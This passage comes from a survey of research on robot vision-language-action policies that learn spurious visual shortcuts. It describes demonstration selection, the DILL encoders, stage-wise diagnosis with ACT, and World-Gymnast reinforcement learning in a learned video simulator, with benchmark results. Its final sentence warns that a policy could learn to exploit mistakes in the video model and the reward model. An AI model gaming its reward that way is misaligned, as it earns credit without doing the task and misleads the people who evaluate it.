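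Other ways of choosing demonstrations did much worse. One trains a classifier to distinguish situations in successful runs from those in failed runs. It attributed the failures to the book stacked on top, which was present in them, but they happened because the background had led the robot to pull the wrong way. Another, which scores demonstrations by consistency, kept too many horizontal pulls because those vary less than vertical ones.

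Agia and colleagues found a related failure that no image test would catch. Most of their demonstrations of putting away a recycling bin showed the robot sliding it, and a minority showed the robot lifting it. They redistributed the weight inside the bin, an invisible change that made sliding unreliable. The original policy failed every time, while the policy trained on the selected demonstrations succeeded in 84% to 88% of runs.

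The method needs test runs in which the cue causes failures, so it can't find a shortcut that the tests never expose. Scoring every demonstration takes about as much compute as training the policy. Demonstrations selected with a small policy also improved π0 on the bin task and a rope-tying task, so the method may need less compute for large models.

### Predicting a future without the background

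*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces DILL (domain-invariant latent lookahead), which changes what the policy learns to predict. DILL first trains two video encoders on altered robot recordings. The task encoder learns to give the same output for one clip under different viewpoints, backgrounds or camera settings. The domain encoder learns to give the same output for different clips with the same alteration. A further loss penalizes overlap in what the two encoders store.

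The policy then learns to predict both the demonstrator's actions and the task encoder's output for the next few frames. Another loss keeps the domain encoder's information out of the policy's representation of the present. After training, the robot runs without either encoder.

Kim and colleagues repeated the swapped-viewpoint test in simulation. Ordinary imitation never succeeded, while DILL succeeded 58% of the time. A version that predicted the future with an ordinary video encoder also never succeeded, although it had trained on the same altered recordings. Predicting the future is therefore not enough if the prediction can include the viewpoint.

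They also ran the image-related parts of LIBERO-Plus, with the outside camera only:

| Method | Clean | Viewpoint | Lighting | Textures | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DILL | 81.6 | 68.4 | 69.4 | 70.0 | 68.7 |
| Imitation with DILL's altered data | 82.0 | 39.3 | 56.8 | 50.5 | 6.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.3 | 10.4 | 76.8 | 93.6 | 49.9 |

DILL averages 69.1% over the four changes, against 57.7% for OpenVLA-OFT. But OpenVLA-OFT is better with new lighting and textures, and it leads by almost 14 points on clean scenes. DILL's advantage comes from viewpoint and noise, two of the kinds of change its encoders trained on. A user whose camera never moves would probably do better with OpenVLA-OFT.

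On a real robot, the swapped test used the target's colour and the viewpoint. Ordinary imitation followed the instruction 29.7% of the time, and DILL 80.2%. A version that predicted the task encoder's present output instead of its future output reached 83.3%, so predicting the future output wasn't what removed the shortcut. In separate tests with visual changes that the encoders had not trained on, such as cast shadows and moving backgrounds, ordinary imitation succeeded 64% of the time, the present-only version 77.2% and DILL 82%. The difference between the last two may be due to chance.

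### Finding which object matters at which moment

A policy may need the object's appearance while picking and the container's while placing. In *What Matters, When?*, Chavan, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested each stage separately with ACT, a policy that predicts short sequences of actions. After training on 100 clean simulated demonstrations per task, ACT succeeded at least 98.5% of the time in clean scenes.

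They then added similar-looking objects to the task in which both the object and the container started at random positions. ACT could still pick and place, but it often chose the wrong object or container. With three extra objects of the target's colour, it picked up the right object only 39.2% of the time, though once it had the right one, it lifted and placed it almost as reliably as before. With two extra containers of the right shape, picking was unaffected, but placing succeeded only 33.9% of the time.

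This diagnosis suggested three repairs. Pasting similar-looking objects into the training images teaches the policy that a matching colour isn't enough. An extra loss directs one part of the network's attention to the object while picking and to the container while placing. The policy also receives a small picture of the object or container that it needs at that moment. The table shows success with both kinds of extra object present:

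| Policy | Simulation, fixed container | Simulation, random container | Real robot, fixed container | Real robot, random container |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ACT | 39.5% | 14.0% | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Pasted objects only | 100.0% | 64.0% | not tested | not tested |
| All three repairs | 94.5% | 88.5% | 13 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

In clean scenes on the real robot, the ordinary and repaired policies performed about equally well, with 15 to 17 successes in 20 attempts. The repaired policy has an unfair advantage because it is given small pictures showing what to look for. On the real robot, a person had to mark the object and container first.

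The simulated policy trained only with pasted objects reacted less internally to the extra objects than the policy with all three repairs did. But it also kept less information about the container's location in its representation and was worse at placing objects.

Chavan and colleagues also tested π0.5 on handling medical instruments, where the right container depends on the state of the instrument. A version trained with a visual marker on the destination chose the right container in 5 of 10 trials without the marker and 10 of 10 with it. It did every other step equally well with or without the marker. With only five trials per step, the results can show which step is the problem but not much more.

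### Editing images at run time or in a learned simulator

BYOVLA, a 2024 method by Hancock, Ren and Majumdar, edits the camera images while the robot works and leaves the policy unchanged. Chavan and colleagues cite it as evidence that vision-language-action models are sensitive to irrelevant content and that editing their input can reduce the problem. The method suits policies that can't be retrained, but, as with input masks, a mistake can hide something the robot needs to see.

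Images can also be edited during training. *World-Gymnast* (Sharma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to further train a policy based on OpenVLA-OFT inside a video model that predicts what the camera would show after each action. A vision-language model gives each simulated attempt a reward of 1 or 0. Because an attempt needs only a starting image and an instruction, an image editor can add unrelated objects to that image. A policy that grabs the wrong object then gets a reward of 0, a correction that imitation learning from clean recordings can't provide.

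On the original tasks in the learned simulator, the policy succeeded 58% of the time after imitation alone, 74% after reinforcement learning and 78% when the training included the edited images. The last two figures have standard errors of 2 to 3 points, so the gain from editing could be chance. Sharma and colleagues also report that the policy trained on edited images was the most robust on new images with added objects, but they give only examples, not success rates.

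On a real robot, plain World-Gymnast put a toy eggplant in a sink in 72% of trials, compared with 4% for imitation, but both methods closed a drawer 62% of the time. These results support reinforcement learning in a learned simulator, but they don't show whether the edited images help a real robot ignore clutter. The video model and the reward model can also be wrong, so a policy could learn to exploit their mistakes.
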